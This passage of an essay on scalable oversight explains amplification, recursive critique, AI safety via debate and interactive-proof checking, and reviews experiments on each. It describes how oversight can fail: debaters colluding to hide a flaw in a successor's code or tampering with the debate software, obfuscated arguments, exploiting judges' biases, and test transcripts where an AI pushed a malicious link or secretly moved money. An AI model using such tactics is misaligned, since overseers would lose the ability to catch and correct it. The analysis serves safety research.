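If each of the 111 calls has an independent 1% chance of a mistake that ruins the final summary, such as naming the wrong murderer, the summary will be wrong about two-thirds of the time (1 − 0.99^111 ≈ 67%).

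One remedy is to make every call three times and take the majority answer. A step then fails only if at least two of its three calls fail, which happens about 0.03% of the time. The summary now succeeds about 97% of the time, with three times the work.

This depends entirely on the copies making independent errors. If 1% of the steps instead mislead every copy, perhaps because the narrator of a passage is lying, all three copies make the same mistake and survival stays at 33%. If half of the errors are shared and half are independent, voting raises survival to only 57%. Human raters with a shared bias have the same problem, and copies of one model are more alike than any group of people.

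The 33% is too pessimistic in one respect, because a summary leaves out most of the book and many mistakes would be dropped along the way. It is also too optimistic, because the summary can lose something important even when every call does its own task correctly. For example, an assistant that sees only pages 11 to 15 may leave out a clue on page 12 because it looks trivial there, and on page 480 the clue turns out to explain everything. A vote among three readers of the same five pages would probably leave it out again.

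### Repairing unreliable parts

Christiano expected amplification to make systems less reliable, for the reason the book example shows. He called the fix "reliability amplification". In *Universality and security amplification*, he imagines many copies of himself working together, each of whom might, one day in a million, feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. The aim is to combine the copies into a team that has this urge only one day in a billion.

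His scheme was to have three copies discuss a decision, each propose an action, and vote for every proposal they approve of. If each copy has a 1% chance of being bad, two or more are bad only 0.03% of the time, and exactly one is bad about 3% of the time. Choosing a proposal at random would let the bad copy win a third of those cases, which would put the failure rate back at 1%. If the two good copies outvote the bad one nine times in ten, the rate falls to about 0.3%. The scheme therefore needs good copies to recognise good proposals more often than chance.

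Comparing the copies' answers is harder than checking whether three calculators agree, because three good summaries of the same pages will use different words. The copies have to work out which differences matter. A bad copy that is much cleverer than the good ones could propose something whose faults they can't see. The discussion also takes time that the copies would otherwise spend on the task.

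Voting doesn't help when a situation causes every copy to misbehave. Christiano treated making such situations rarer or harder to find as a separate problem, which he called security amplification. One approach is to show each copy so little of the problem that hardly anything it sees could make it misbehave. But copies that see less also understand less, which makes it harder for the team to do difficult tasks.

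Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) objected to the overall scheme because of this kind of conflict. Christiano's answers to one of his questions seemed to make other difficulties worse, and Yudkowsky could see no "consistent simultaneous setting of the variables where this whole scheme works". He considered the difficulties severe rather than technical.

Christiano had already written part of the worry down as a condition. Say that a round of capability amplification adds Δ′ to the system's capability and multiplies its failure rate by R′, while a round of reliability amplification divides the failure rate by R and costs Δ in capability. Alternating between them can improve both only if

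Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R.

For example, suppose a capability round adds 3 units of capability and makes failures 100 times as common, while a reliability round makes them one tenth as common. Two reliability rounds then restore the original failure rate. If each of these lowers capability by 1 unit, the system ends up 1 unit more capable than it started. If each lowers it by 2 units, the system ends up 1 unit less capable, and repeating the cycle weakens it further. Christiano thought it plausible that the condition holds but was not sure. These quantities seem hard to measure for a person working with language models.

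### The first experiments

The 2018 experiments by Christiano and colleagues tested whether the loop could learn at all without anyone supplying correct answers to the hard questions. They used five computational puzzles, with a short program as the overseer instead of a person. In one puzzle, a rule sends each of 64 items to another item, and the model has to predict where an item ends up after dozens of steps. To find where 20 steps lead, the overseer queries the model for where 10 steps lead, and then for where another 10 lead from there.

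The model learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers, with about twice the computation per question. Learning to split questions took between 6,000 and 24,000 examples, depending on the puzzle, whereas learning to solve the puzzles from correct answers took tens of millions.

Amplification can work even when a problem doesn't divide neatly into parts, as in the puzzle of finding the shortest route through a network. The overseer asks how far each of two possible next stops is from the destination and keeps the closer one. The answers start out random and gradually improve.

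Christiano and colleagues said that the experiments provide no evidence about whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks. They had written a correct way to split each puzzle before training began, but nobody has such a method for most of the tasks amplification is meant for.

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) moved to a real task with human labellers. They trained GPT-3 to summarise entire novels in the way described above, first summarising small sections and then summarising those summaries. The labellers wrote example summaries and compared the model's attempts. They could do this quickly without having read the whole book because the model had already summarised the parts.

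The resulting summaries were sensible for most books, but matched the quality of human-written ones for only about 5%. This is good evidence that decomposition saves the supervisor's time, but weaker evidence about whether it extends what the supervisor can evaluate, since any of the labelers could have judged a summary by spending a few days reading the novel.

### Do hard tasks come apart?

Christiano himself posed a difficult test of decomposability in *Capability amplification*. A team of people who have never encountered calculus, and who each work for only one day, must write a very good textbook on general relativity. The natural approach is for at least one member to learn the theory, but a day may be too short for that. Otherwise, the understanding has to be spread across many people, who must write sentences that explain the theory correctly even though none of them understands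 it. Christiano thought this sounded like a hard problem, and that ordinary ways of collaborating mostly fail to address it.

In 2018, he and his colleagues gave several reasons for optimism. The collaboration does not have to be efficient, because if ten copies working together do only 10% better than one copy alone, their answers are still worth training on. The copies can work one after another, which helps with tasks that are hard to do in parallel. And human organisations often do much better than individuals despite politics and conflicting interests, which copies of one model supposedly would not have.

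The comparison with organisations is weaker than it looks. A company can send an engineer to study for two years, and she comes back able to understand the whole design. Distillation might do something similar for a model, but the person H still works for only a day and still has to judge how the pieces fit together.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested decomposition on a wider range of tasks. They used the language model GPT-5-mini and paid online raters who were not specialists. The model split each question into about nine subtasks on average, answered each one and gave a confidence score. It passed subtasks with a score below 0.8 to a person, who could also correct the others, and then combined everything into a final answer. Xu and colleagues tried this on 122 test questions where the model had been least confident. The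 unaided scores are majority votes:

| Task | People unaided | With delegation | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions that need several searches | 45% | 55% | 30% |
| Questions about long stories | 37.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Obscure expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 50% | 8% | 33% |

The results on the factual questions come closest to the goal of amplification, because people and the model together did better than either alone. These questions are chains of separate facts, such as which politician joined a council in the year that two other things happened. The model was often unsure of a particular link, and people, who took on nearly half of the subtasks, could look each one up. But the test had only 20 such questions, so the ten-point gain over unaided people is a difference of two questions. The 18% on the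 expert questions is likewise two correct answers out of eleven.

The gain on the stories is less impressive than it looks. The model passed only 0.5% of the story subtasks to people, and the final score equals what the model scored alone. Xu and colleagues credit the decomposition with focusing attention on the relevant passages, but the result could be explained more simply if the model answered the questions and people contributed almost nothing.

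On the science questions, the parts depended on one another, and most could not be looked up separately. Sometimes the model answered every subtask with a confidence of at least 0.90, passed none to a person and still reached the wrong answer. Nothing in the final step could catch this. (The unaided 50% may be slightly flattering, because the correct answer was always the first option, and people chose it more often than they chose the first option elsewhere.)

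In a test of deception detection, raters judged whether an AI assistant's behaviour in a transcript was suspicious. Their unaided accuracy on three sets of transcripts was 57%, 17% and 100%, but with delegation it fell to zero on all three. The paper's introduction gives the change as zero points, but the detailed results show that accuracy itself fell to zero.

The subtasks from two transcripts illustrate the reason. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click on a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The model produced ten subtasks about weeds, groundcover plants and keeping cats away. In the other, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. The model produced 14 subtasks about spreadsheet columns and payment checks, answered them all confidently and left none for a person. None of the subtasks in either case was about whether the assistant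 was behaving suspiciously, so nobody had the chance to judge that.

Only ten transcripts from each set went through delegation, so the zeros are not a precise estimate of the rate. The failure also came from one prompt, and a better one might prevent it. Xu and colleagues suggest telling the model to check, for each part, whether the behaviour fits the assistant's stated goal. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) have since tested a version in which the model states the overall objective and explains why each subtask matters. The failure still matters because detecting deception is one of the main things developers want an overseer for, and deception often consists of steps that look normal one at a time.

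### A competent enough start

Amplification also needs a starting overseer good enough to improve with help. *Capability amplification* describes this requirement using obstructions. An obstruction is a division of all possible systems into a lower and an upper group, where no system in the lower group can be amplified into one as good as any system in the upper group. A process that starts in the lower group stays there, however many rounds it runs.

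A simple model shows how such a line can arise. Suppose amplification takes the majority answer of three copies on a yes-or-no question, the copies' errors are independent, and distillation loses nothing. A system that starts at 60% accuracy goes to 65%, 72%, 80% and 90% over four rounds. One that starts at 40% goes to 35%, 28%, 20% and 10%. The minimum competence here is 50%. A system can be above it on one kind of question and below it on another, as the human raters were with ordinary and misleading items.

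Christiano's example of an obstruction is information that an overseer cannot reach in the time available. If understanding what someone values takes more than a day of contact with them, a procedure that consults people for a day at a time may never reach that understanding. He did not think this obstruction was serious, because a system with a basic grasp of human preferences could remain under human control and learn the rest later.

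A reader pointed out in a comment on the post that if amplification worked efficiently from any starting point, one could begin with a randomly initialised neural network and solve the whole problem. Access to a weak system is therefore no advantage in itself. The proposal depends on people being a much better starting point, and on careful people being able to overcome their individual limits with enough time and help. It is an open question whether this holds for a task like the relativity textbook.

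### What distillation has to preserve

Each round gains ability through amplification and loses some through distillation. In the 2018 experiments, the model was always less accurate than the amplified system it was learning to imitate. If amplification improves performance by 10% and distillation then loses 5%, performance rises by 4.5% per round and about 55% over ten rounds. If distillation loses 10% instead, performance falls by 1% per round. A small gain from amplification is therefore enough only when distillation is very accurate.

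Distillation also has to preserve good intent. Christiano and colleagues argued that copies of a model are easier to coordinate than people because they are all trained exclusively to solve the problem they are given, so nobody has to manage their incentives. This assumes that training gives the copies the intended goal, which the method would have to achieve. Training on H's answers selects for a model that gives such answers during training, and a model could do that while pursuing a different goal.

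The survey *AI Alignment* separates the accuracy of feedback from whether the agent adopts the intended goal. Even if a reward model described exactly what people want, the agent trained on it could pursue another goal. To prevent this, the survey looks to transparency tools, which let people examine what happens inside a model. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version of amplification in which a person inspects the model M whenever training changes it, with M itself as the assistant. This may work well for finding innocent mistakes, but if M has started to hide something, the person is relying on M to help find it.

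Recursive reward modelling is more sensitive to the overseer's mistakes than imitation is. A model that imitates the overseer's answers repeats the overseer's mistakes about as often as the overseer makes them, whereas training on the overseer's judgements can amplify those mistakes, as in RLHF. The assistants that help the overseer therefore have to improve the overseer's judgement faster than the model in training learns to exploit the remaining errors.

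### Critiques of critiques

Leike's levels also assume that judging stays easier than producing at each higher level. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*. They reasoned that a person has to produce a critique too, so checking a critique should be easier than writing one, and checking that check should be easier still.

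Their 32 participants answered multiple-choice exam questions. Other participants from the same group saw two answers to a question, wrote a critique comparing them and gave their own answer. Someone else then compared two such critiques. A critique of critiques builds on two answers and two critiques, so it takes about as much effort as five separate answers. For a fair comparison, the last column shows the best result from simply voting with the same effort, using either five answers or three critiques:

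| Exam, 64 questions each | One answer | Critique of critiques | Best vote for the same effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 60.9% | 60.8% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 90.6% | 86.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Figure reasoning | 65.0% | 79.7% | 78.1% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 85.9% | 84.9% |

Critiques of critiques were much more accurate than single answers, but most of that gain came from the extra effort. One question is worth 1.6 points, so on four of the five exams the advantage over voting was about one question or less. A third level of critique did somewhat better, beating the best vote by 3.9 points in English and 2.6 in mathematics.

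In the more relevant experiment, people judged a language model on questions that were too hard for most of them. On difficult mathematics, they scored 44% alone. With the larger of two models, they scored 69% when comparing two of its answers, 70% when comparing two of its critiques, and 66% at the third level. The 70% was about six points higher than the model's own score on the same task. With the smaller model, people's scores at the three levels were 53%, 56% and 55% in mathematics, and 59%, 67% and 64% on an English exam.

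People added to the model's judgement for two levels of critique, and then the benefit began to shrink, though with only a few dozen questions the drop could be chance. The models did poorly at the higher levels, which is a problem if they are meant to assist people there. They also hadn't been trained to get wrong answers past the judge, which training on these judgements could teach them to do.

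### Knowing which level a task is on

Even if every level works, developers have to know which one a task belongs to. Leike regarded this as a core open problem, because assistants at the higher levels do work that people can't evaluate directly, and developers have to know when to trust it. A model might understand the levels better than its developers do. In his example, a model in training for level 3 recognises a level 4 task and realises that it can do whatever it wants. Developers could recursively check a random sample of an assistant's own work, but Leike did not know how they would reliably tell the levels apart.

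The confidence threshold used by Xu and colleagues is a simple attempt at this, since it uses the model's confidence to identify which subtasks are beyond it. On the deception transcripts, the model's confidence did not predict whether it was right. A randomly chosen correct verdict had higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one only about half the time. They tried 19 ways of measuring confidence and 20 ways of adjusting the results, and none did noticeably better than chance. Confidence failed to show where a person should step in even though the model had no reason to hide its mistakes in this study.

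Leike's most practical answer is that developers may not need many levels. When an audience member suggested staying at level 2, he agreed that this would get developers very far. For alignment research, level 2 covers all work that has no flaws people would recognise if an assistant pointed them out. This requires an assistant that does point out such flaws, even when the research is about how to control systems like itself.

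## Debate before a weaker judge

An AI assistant checking AI work may have little reason to report flaws in work like its own. In debate, two AI systems argue before a judge who knows less than either of them. One gains only when the other loses, so each has an incentive to expose what the other leaves out. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train systems whose work people can't judge directly.

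### The game

A debate in its simplest form has five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "the winner is whoever said the most useful true thing".
5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses, which makes the game zero-sum.

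The debaters can be two copies of one network trained by self-play, as AlphaZero was at Go. After training, the network can answer questions without debating them. People don't have to judge every training debate, because a model trained to predict their verdicts can judge the rest, as in RLHF.

Making debaters state their answers first helps the honest one. In a small experiment by Irving and colleagues, debaters revealed six pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier acting as the judge. The honest debater won 88.9% of the games when the liar had to name a digit in advance, but only 74.4% when the liar could change its answer.

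Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example of how a debate can narrow. One AI system has written a change to a company's software that is too long for the judge to read, and a second system reviews it:

1. The coder claims that the change works.
2. The reviewer replies that one function returns the wrong value on a certain input.
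3. The coder traces the function on that input and argues that the value is right.
4. The reviewer disputes a single step of the trace, where the function calls a library (code that someone else wrote). The library, it claims, does not behave as the coder assumed.
5. The coder cites the library's documentation.
6. The reviewer answers that the company runs a different version from the one in the documentation.

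The judge now only has to look up which version the company runs, and never has to understand the change as a whole.

This works because the debate follows one line of argument and each side concedes whatever it does not dispute. If the reviewer stopped arguing about the library at step 6 and attacked a different function, it would lose, because switching arguments counts as conceding. Irving and colleagues compare this to watching one game of Go between strong players. The best opening move depends on all the games that could follow, which are too many to examine, but a single well-played game is evidence about which opening was better.

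### What a fixed judge can decide

To show how far this could go in principle, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a computer program H that runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. They then asked which problems H could decide with different kinds of help:

| Help for the judge | What H decides | Class of problems |
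|---|---|---|
| None | Whether H accepts the question q | P |
| One adviser | Whether there is an x that makes H accept q | NP |
| Two debaters, one statement each | Whether there is an x that makes H accept q whatever the reply y | Σ₂P |
| Two debaters, many statements each | The same, with further replies to replies | PSPACE |

On its own, the judge can answer only questions it can work out quickly. An adviser can help by giving it a solution to check, such as a completed sudoku. An adviser can't show in the same way that a chess move is best, because that depends on every possible reply, but a second debater can supply the strongest reply. If the number of statements can grow with the length of the question, two perfect debaters let the same judge decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

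Counting prime numbers shows how the judge avoids the work. There are six primes up to 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Suppose Alice claims that there are seven:

1. Alice has to split her count, so she claims four primes from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob disputes the second range.
2. She claims two from 9 to 12 and one from 13 to 16. Bob disputes the first range.
3. She claims one from 9 to 10 and one from 11 to 12. Bob disputes the first range again.
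4. She claims that 9 is prime and 10 is not. The judge notices that 9 is 3 × 3, and Alice loses.

The judge did some addition and tested one number. A dispute about the primes up to a million would take about 20 halvings, and one about the primes up to a 300-digit number would take about 1,000, although no computer could list all of those primes. But Bob has to know the true count in every range, and the theorem assumes that the debaters can compute anything. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real systems to reach all of PSPACE, though it suggests that the judge need not be what limits the system.

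The judge is the same in every row of the table, and only the help the judge receives improves. A debate between tenth-generation models could have the same human judge as one between first-generation models. Supervision improves only if the debaters find better arguments and objections, and if the judge can still follow these at the point where they end. In amplification, by contrast, the overseer is a person working with copies of the latest model, so each round produces a new overseer, which can inherit the last model's errors.

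The two methods are otherwise closely related. Irving and colleagues arrived at debate while trying to understand amplification, and in theory both can answer any question in PSPACE. They differ in who chooses what to examine. In standard amplification, a person or a model imitating one picks the subquestions, while in debate an opponent picks the point to attack and may find one that no person would have thought of. Suppose someone wants the best of 1,000 holiday destinations and can only compare two at a time. Amplification would need about ten rounds of comparisons, as in a knockout tournament. In a debate, Alice names a destination and Bob names a better one if it exists, so the judge makes only one comparison.

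### What has to be true in practice

Irving and colleagues rest the whole proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some fields and not others. It seems likely to hold when a lie has to fit many facts that the opponent can produce one at a time. It is less clear for conclusions that rest on many weak pieces of evidence, because a debate examines only one of them closely. A debater can summarize the evidence and let the opponent attack any part of it. This works if the parts simply add up, but nobody has shown that it works in general.

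The opponent also has to contribute something the judge lacks. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports experiments with AI judges in which debate helped in only three of five model pairings, the three where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The judge doesn't need to understand everything the debaters say. Suppose the debaters agree that a construction in category theory, a branch of mathematics, is the "left adjoint" of a "forgetful functor", and that forgetful functors and left adjoints are both unique. If Alice then denies that the construction is unique, a judge who knows none of these terms can still see that she is wrong. But people may not be good at checking such inferences, or at following a hundred of them in a row. They may also reject a sound argument because they dislike its conclusion.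 Irving and colleagues think there is a threshold of judging ability, much like the minimum competence that amplification needs at the start, above which only the debaters limit the method. They do not know whether people are above it.

Failure does less harm if it is visible, so the judge can reward a debater who admits ignorance and shows that the question can't be settled in the time allowed. Setting the standard for this reward requires care, because the debates are useless if admitting ignorance always wins.

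### Why the debaters should not cooperate

The zero-sum score removes the usual reason to cooperate, since Bob loses whatever Alice gains from an unchallenged lie. Playing many debates in a row doesn't change this, because the debaters never have a surplus to share. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, but rejected the idea because the debaters could then settle on a consistent set of lies, and nobody has a definition of honesty that would catch them.

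This reasoning applies only to debaters that try to win. If both are copies of one network, and that network has acquired a goal outside the game, such as getting a hidden flaw into its successor's code, both copies may serve that goal better by not mentioning the flaw. The judge would then see two experts agreeing. Training discourages this collusion because a copy that reveals the flaw wins the debate, which reinforces revealing it. But this works only if a copy at least occasionally reveals the flaw during training.

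A capable debater might also tamper with the software that runs the debate, so that both sides always win. Irving and colleagues reply that the opponent could win by reporting the attempt. This again assumes that the opponent is trying to win. They also suggest letting each debater see the other's internal activations (the numbers a network computes on the way to its output). Deliberate lies would then be easy to detect, though perhaps still hard to refute before the judge.

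Training also has to find near-optimal play. Self-play has done so in Go and chess, but no theory guaranteed this. The debaters could become honest, lose their skill at exposing lies because they no longer need it, and then lose to a copy that starts lying again. It is also unknown whether near-optimal play is nearly honest. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) sets out to analyse the zero-sum game for superintelligent debaters, noting that the 2018 paper mentions the game only briefly and does not analyse it.

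### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on debates about physics problems in which people took all the roles. Barnes and Christiano found ways to stop several dishonest tactics. For example, they introduced cross-examination to deal with ambiguous statements. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the organisers save a copy of that debater, which the opponent can question later. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it can't adjust its meaning to suit. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends the theoretical reach of debate beyond PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long.

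They could not stop one tactic, which they called the obfuscated argument. Suppose a dishonest debater defends a false conclusion with an argument of 1,000 steps, of which 999 are true. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, so they know one step is bad, but neither knows which. The honest debater can only say that each step has a 0.1% chance of being the bad one. A step the judge picks at random will almost certainly be true, and the judge would have to examine 950 steps for a 95% chance of finding the flaw.

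An honest debater may need 1,000 steps to support a true conclusion. A dishonest opponent can then claim that one of the steps must be wrong but that it is hard to tell which. The judge would hear the same exchange if the argument really were flawed.

Barnes and Christiano describe how a debater could build such an argument without knowing where the flaw is. The debater picks a relevant claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong, argues that the claim supports the answer, and repeats. If the answer is wrong, the chance that ten independent claims of this kind are all true is about one in a thousand. The debater has therefore almost certainly assumed something false, and one can argue for nearly anything from enough false assumptions.

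Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody could factor when they wrote. Quick tests show it is not prime. A dishonest debater who claims it is prime can argue that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but an honest debater who could always tell which would be able to factor RSA-2048. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge for long, since a judge could learn that factoring is hard while the prime test is easy to prove correct. They were more worried about physics, where they could build obfuscated arguments for every question they had been studying and found no feature that distinguished these from honest arguments. They partly wrote out two honest arguments for comparison, and each had about 30 steps with less than half of it expanded. The judge often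 had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a single step.

The problem arises because experts often know things for reasons that don't resemble an argument a layperson could check. A physicist may see at once from long experience with similar problems that an iceberg will tip over, but still be unable to say which of 60 elementary steps in someone else's argument is wrong.

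Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the honest debater has realistic computing power, debate can be trusted only for problems in the class MA. These problems have complete written proofs that a quick checker can verify, using some random choices. MA is closely related to NP, the class of problems the judge could already handle with one adviser, so in theory debate loses most of the benefit of a second debater. Barnes and Christiano believed this limitation also affects amplification. It could arise there, for example, when a person splits a question into parts that the assistants cannot answer reliably.

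### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by having one debater write out every step of the argument in enough detail that a person could check each one. The other debater reads it all and either accepts the result or names one wrong step, and the judge checks only that step. An opponent with time to read every line can find the flaw.

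"Doubly efficient" means that both the honest debater and the judge need only limited resources. If the work takes T steps, the honest debater needs roughly T log T steps to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements does not grow with T. For example, raters checking a legal contract written by an AI system would look at a fixed number of sentences, however long the contract was.

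Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved this first for judgements that always come out the same way, then for judgements that vary from person to person. Their example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn, in which debater A must leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. For one study, A predicts that 75% of people would see such a flaw. If B objects, the organisers ask a sample of raters, and A wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%.

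When human judgements vary, the theorem also requires that small shifts in them don't add up to a large change in the final answer. If the probability of each judgement moves by at most ε, the probability of the final answer must move by at most Kε, where K is a constant. An average over many studies easily meets this condition, but a conclusion that fails if any one of 1,000 judgements changes does not, because K could then be as large as the number of steps. The basic protocol accepts true claims at least 60% of the time and false ones at most 40% of the time. Repeating it and taking the majority verdict widens this gap.

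The number of human judgements is fixed but may not be small, and it grows with K². With the constants in the published protocol and K = 1, a single objection would require roughly 20 million judgements. The constants were presumably chosen to make the proof work, and a version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked in Lean uses different ones, but "constant" here describes how the number grows and gives little indication of the budget needed.

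The theorem assumes that the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately. It also assumes that an argument exists that a person could check in full, given enough time, and that the AI system can write it down. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why this second condition may fail even for short pieces of AI reasoning. If the length of the human-readable version grows with the cube of the AI version's length, 1,000 steps become a billion. The debaters would then have to explore the long version selectively, guided by the short one, which brings back recursion and obfuscated arguments. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), a later proposal for a new protocol, similarly describes the classes of problems with provably correct protocols as limited, and the original promise of breaking down very complex problems as still in doubt.

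### Putting a probability on every part

In a 2025 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues returned to recursion and gave the two debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. Alice therefore has to find a flaw in Bob's probabilities, whereas in the original game Bob had to find the flaw in Alice's argument. If neither of them can find a flaw, Bob wins.

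In the 1,000-step argument with one hidden flaw, Bob can assign each step a 99.9% probability of being true. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, so she can't pick a step on which he is noticeably wrong. If we treat the steps as independent, his probabilities imply only about a 37% chance (0.999^1000) that every step is true, so the argument fails.

But Bob can treat a sound argument in the same way. An honest Alice may know that all 1,000 steps are true, but she can only show that Bob is wrong about any one of them by a tenth of a percentage point. To win, she needs an argument that still holds if each step is slightly doubtful. If any 600 of 1,000 pieces of evidence would establish her conclusion, it doesn't matter whether Bob rates each at 99% or 99.9%. To reject the conclusion, he would have to rate many of them far too low, and Alice could easily expose that.

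Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this requirement stability, which means roughly that small changes in the probabilities of individual subclaims must not have a large effect on the original claim. For software, Alice might supply so many tests that the code very likely works even if no single test proves much. Under this and some other conditions, they prove two things:

- An honest prover with a stable argument, built from subclaims that she can settle, can win against any dishonest estimator.
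- An honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, even if her argument is unstable, with a computing effort comparable to hers.

Only the first result needs stability. If the prover cannot find a stable argument for a true claim, the protocol rejects the claim. This makes the protocol less useful but does not let a false claim through.

The second result holds on average over a range of questions, so it does not exclude rare failures. The proof constructs the honest estimator by repeatedly playing the prover against herself, which is possible only once her strategy is fixed. In ordinary self-play both sides keep changing, and nobody has proved that training would find the same estimator. Stability is also easy to define incorrectly. According to a footnote in the July 2026 revision, an earlier version did so, which caused an error in the main theorem. Three researchers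 who have since become coauthors found and fixed the error.

Much therefore depends on how many important truths have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider the stability requirement natural, because one should distrust a conclusion that depends on the exact combination of many imprecise judgements. That is reasonable for a forecast or a policy recommendation, but less reassuring for a long safety argument in which every step is necessary.

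### How little the judge has to read

Researchers have separately studied how much of a debate the judge has to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits (single yes-or-no values) a judge must read from the question and transcript combined to be sure of the right verdict.

Suppose the disputed computation is a circuit of a million logic gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one that he says is wrong. The judge needs about 20 bits to read which gate Bob means and three more for the gate's two inputs and its output, 23 in total. For a billion gates, the total is 33. Harder problems in PSPACE also require the debaters to do the judge's work after a full debate. Alice writes out how the judge would reach a verdict, and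 Bob looks for a mistake in it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that debate can decide a problem with a number of queries proportional to the logarithm of the input's length if and only if the problem is in PSPACE/poly, a slight extension of PSPACE. A judge who picks queries at random cannot do much better. In their conclusion, they say that an input of a million bits needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. That is close to the minimum for any problem that depends on the whole input. The upper limit they prove can be several times larger, because it also depends on how much work judging the debate takes.

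The reduction in checking is still impressive, but the debaters again have unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether such short checks would be enough for realistic debaters, and whether debates between language models behave similarly.

### Errors that a debater can aim for

Because the judge reads so little, the verdict can also depend on one small judgement, and a dishonest debater may get to choose which one. Suppose a judge is right about 99% of the steps in a 1,000-step argument. If the disputed step were chosen at random, the judge would get it wrong in one debate out of a hundred. But a debater who knows which ten correct steps look wrong to people can object to one of those every time. The judge's average accuracy on single steps is then almost useless for predicting who will win.

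The theorem on doubly-efficient debate assumes that human judgements may vary at random but that their overall tendency is correct. If 75% of raters see a flaw in the caffeine study, then 75% is the right answer by definition. The theorem therefore does not cover a judge who is simply wrong on some questions, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open in 2023 whether debate could still work with such a judge.

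*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that Voudouris and colleagues (2026) showed that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argued on theoretical grounds that diverse juries might reduce the risk. As with votes among raters, a jury would help only with mistakes that most of its members don't share.

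Shared mistakes may be common. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), judges sided with the debater who used a cognitive bias about 62% of the time. The few judges who mentioned a bias when explaining their verdict sided with that debater about as often as the rest. Judges who decided by looking for inconsistencies sided with that debater in only two of eight cases, which is encouraging, but eight cases are far too few to rely on.

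### One model and a series of checks

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) proposes that a person question a single model about one claim, which removes the risk of two debaters cooperating. An answer counts as evidence only if it passes a check with a known limit on how often a false claim could pass, whatever the model says. The person accepts the claim after enough passed checks and rejects it if any check fails or time runs out.

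Zhang and colleagues prove that the chance of ever accepting a false claim stays below a level that the person chooses in advance, even if the model is extremely capable and adapts its answers. They also give a minimum chance of accepting a true claim, which depends on how reliably the model answers and the person checks. In the theorems about debate above, human judgements help define what is correct, whereas this proof allows for human mistakes. The limits it assumes on false passes and human mistakes have to come from each application.

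How useful this is depends on how much a single check can reveal. A classic test for errors in the product of two matrices (grids of numbers) misses a wrong answer at most half the time, so a wrong answer passes five tests at most about 3% of the time. If the person carries out each test correctly 98% of the time, a right answer passes all five about 90% of the time.

Random checks work less well for a conference schedule. Suppose the schedule violates one of its 50 requirements, and the organiser checks requirements at random, possibly repeating some. Each check has a 98% chance of missing the violation. The organiser would need 149 checks to bring the chance of accepting the schedule below 5%, so it would be better to check all 50 requirements once. An obfuscated argument is like this schedule with thousands of requirements, and debate is meant to avoid the search by having an opponent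 point to the violated one.

A model could do the checks instead of a person, but only if someone could limit how often it passes false claims against every strategy, including those that exploit its biases. Good average performance would not be enough. The structure of the task provides this limit for a schedule or a matrix, but nobody can yet say how likely a question is to expose a bad research plan when a capable model is answering.

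## Whether AI help makes a weaker judge more accurate

The theorems about debate assume a judge who is reliable enough. Only experiments can show whether real judges meet that assumption and whether AI help makes them more accurate. But experimenters cannot score the results on a task that nobody can judge.

### Tests with known answers

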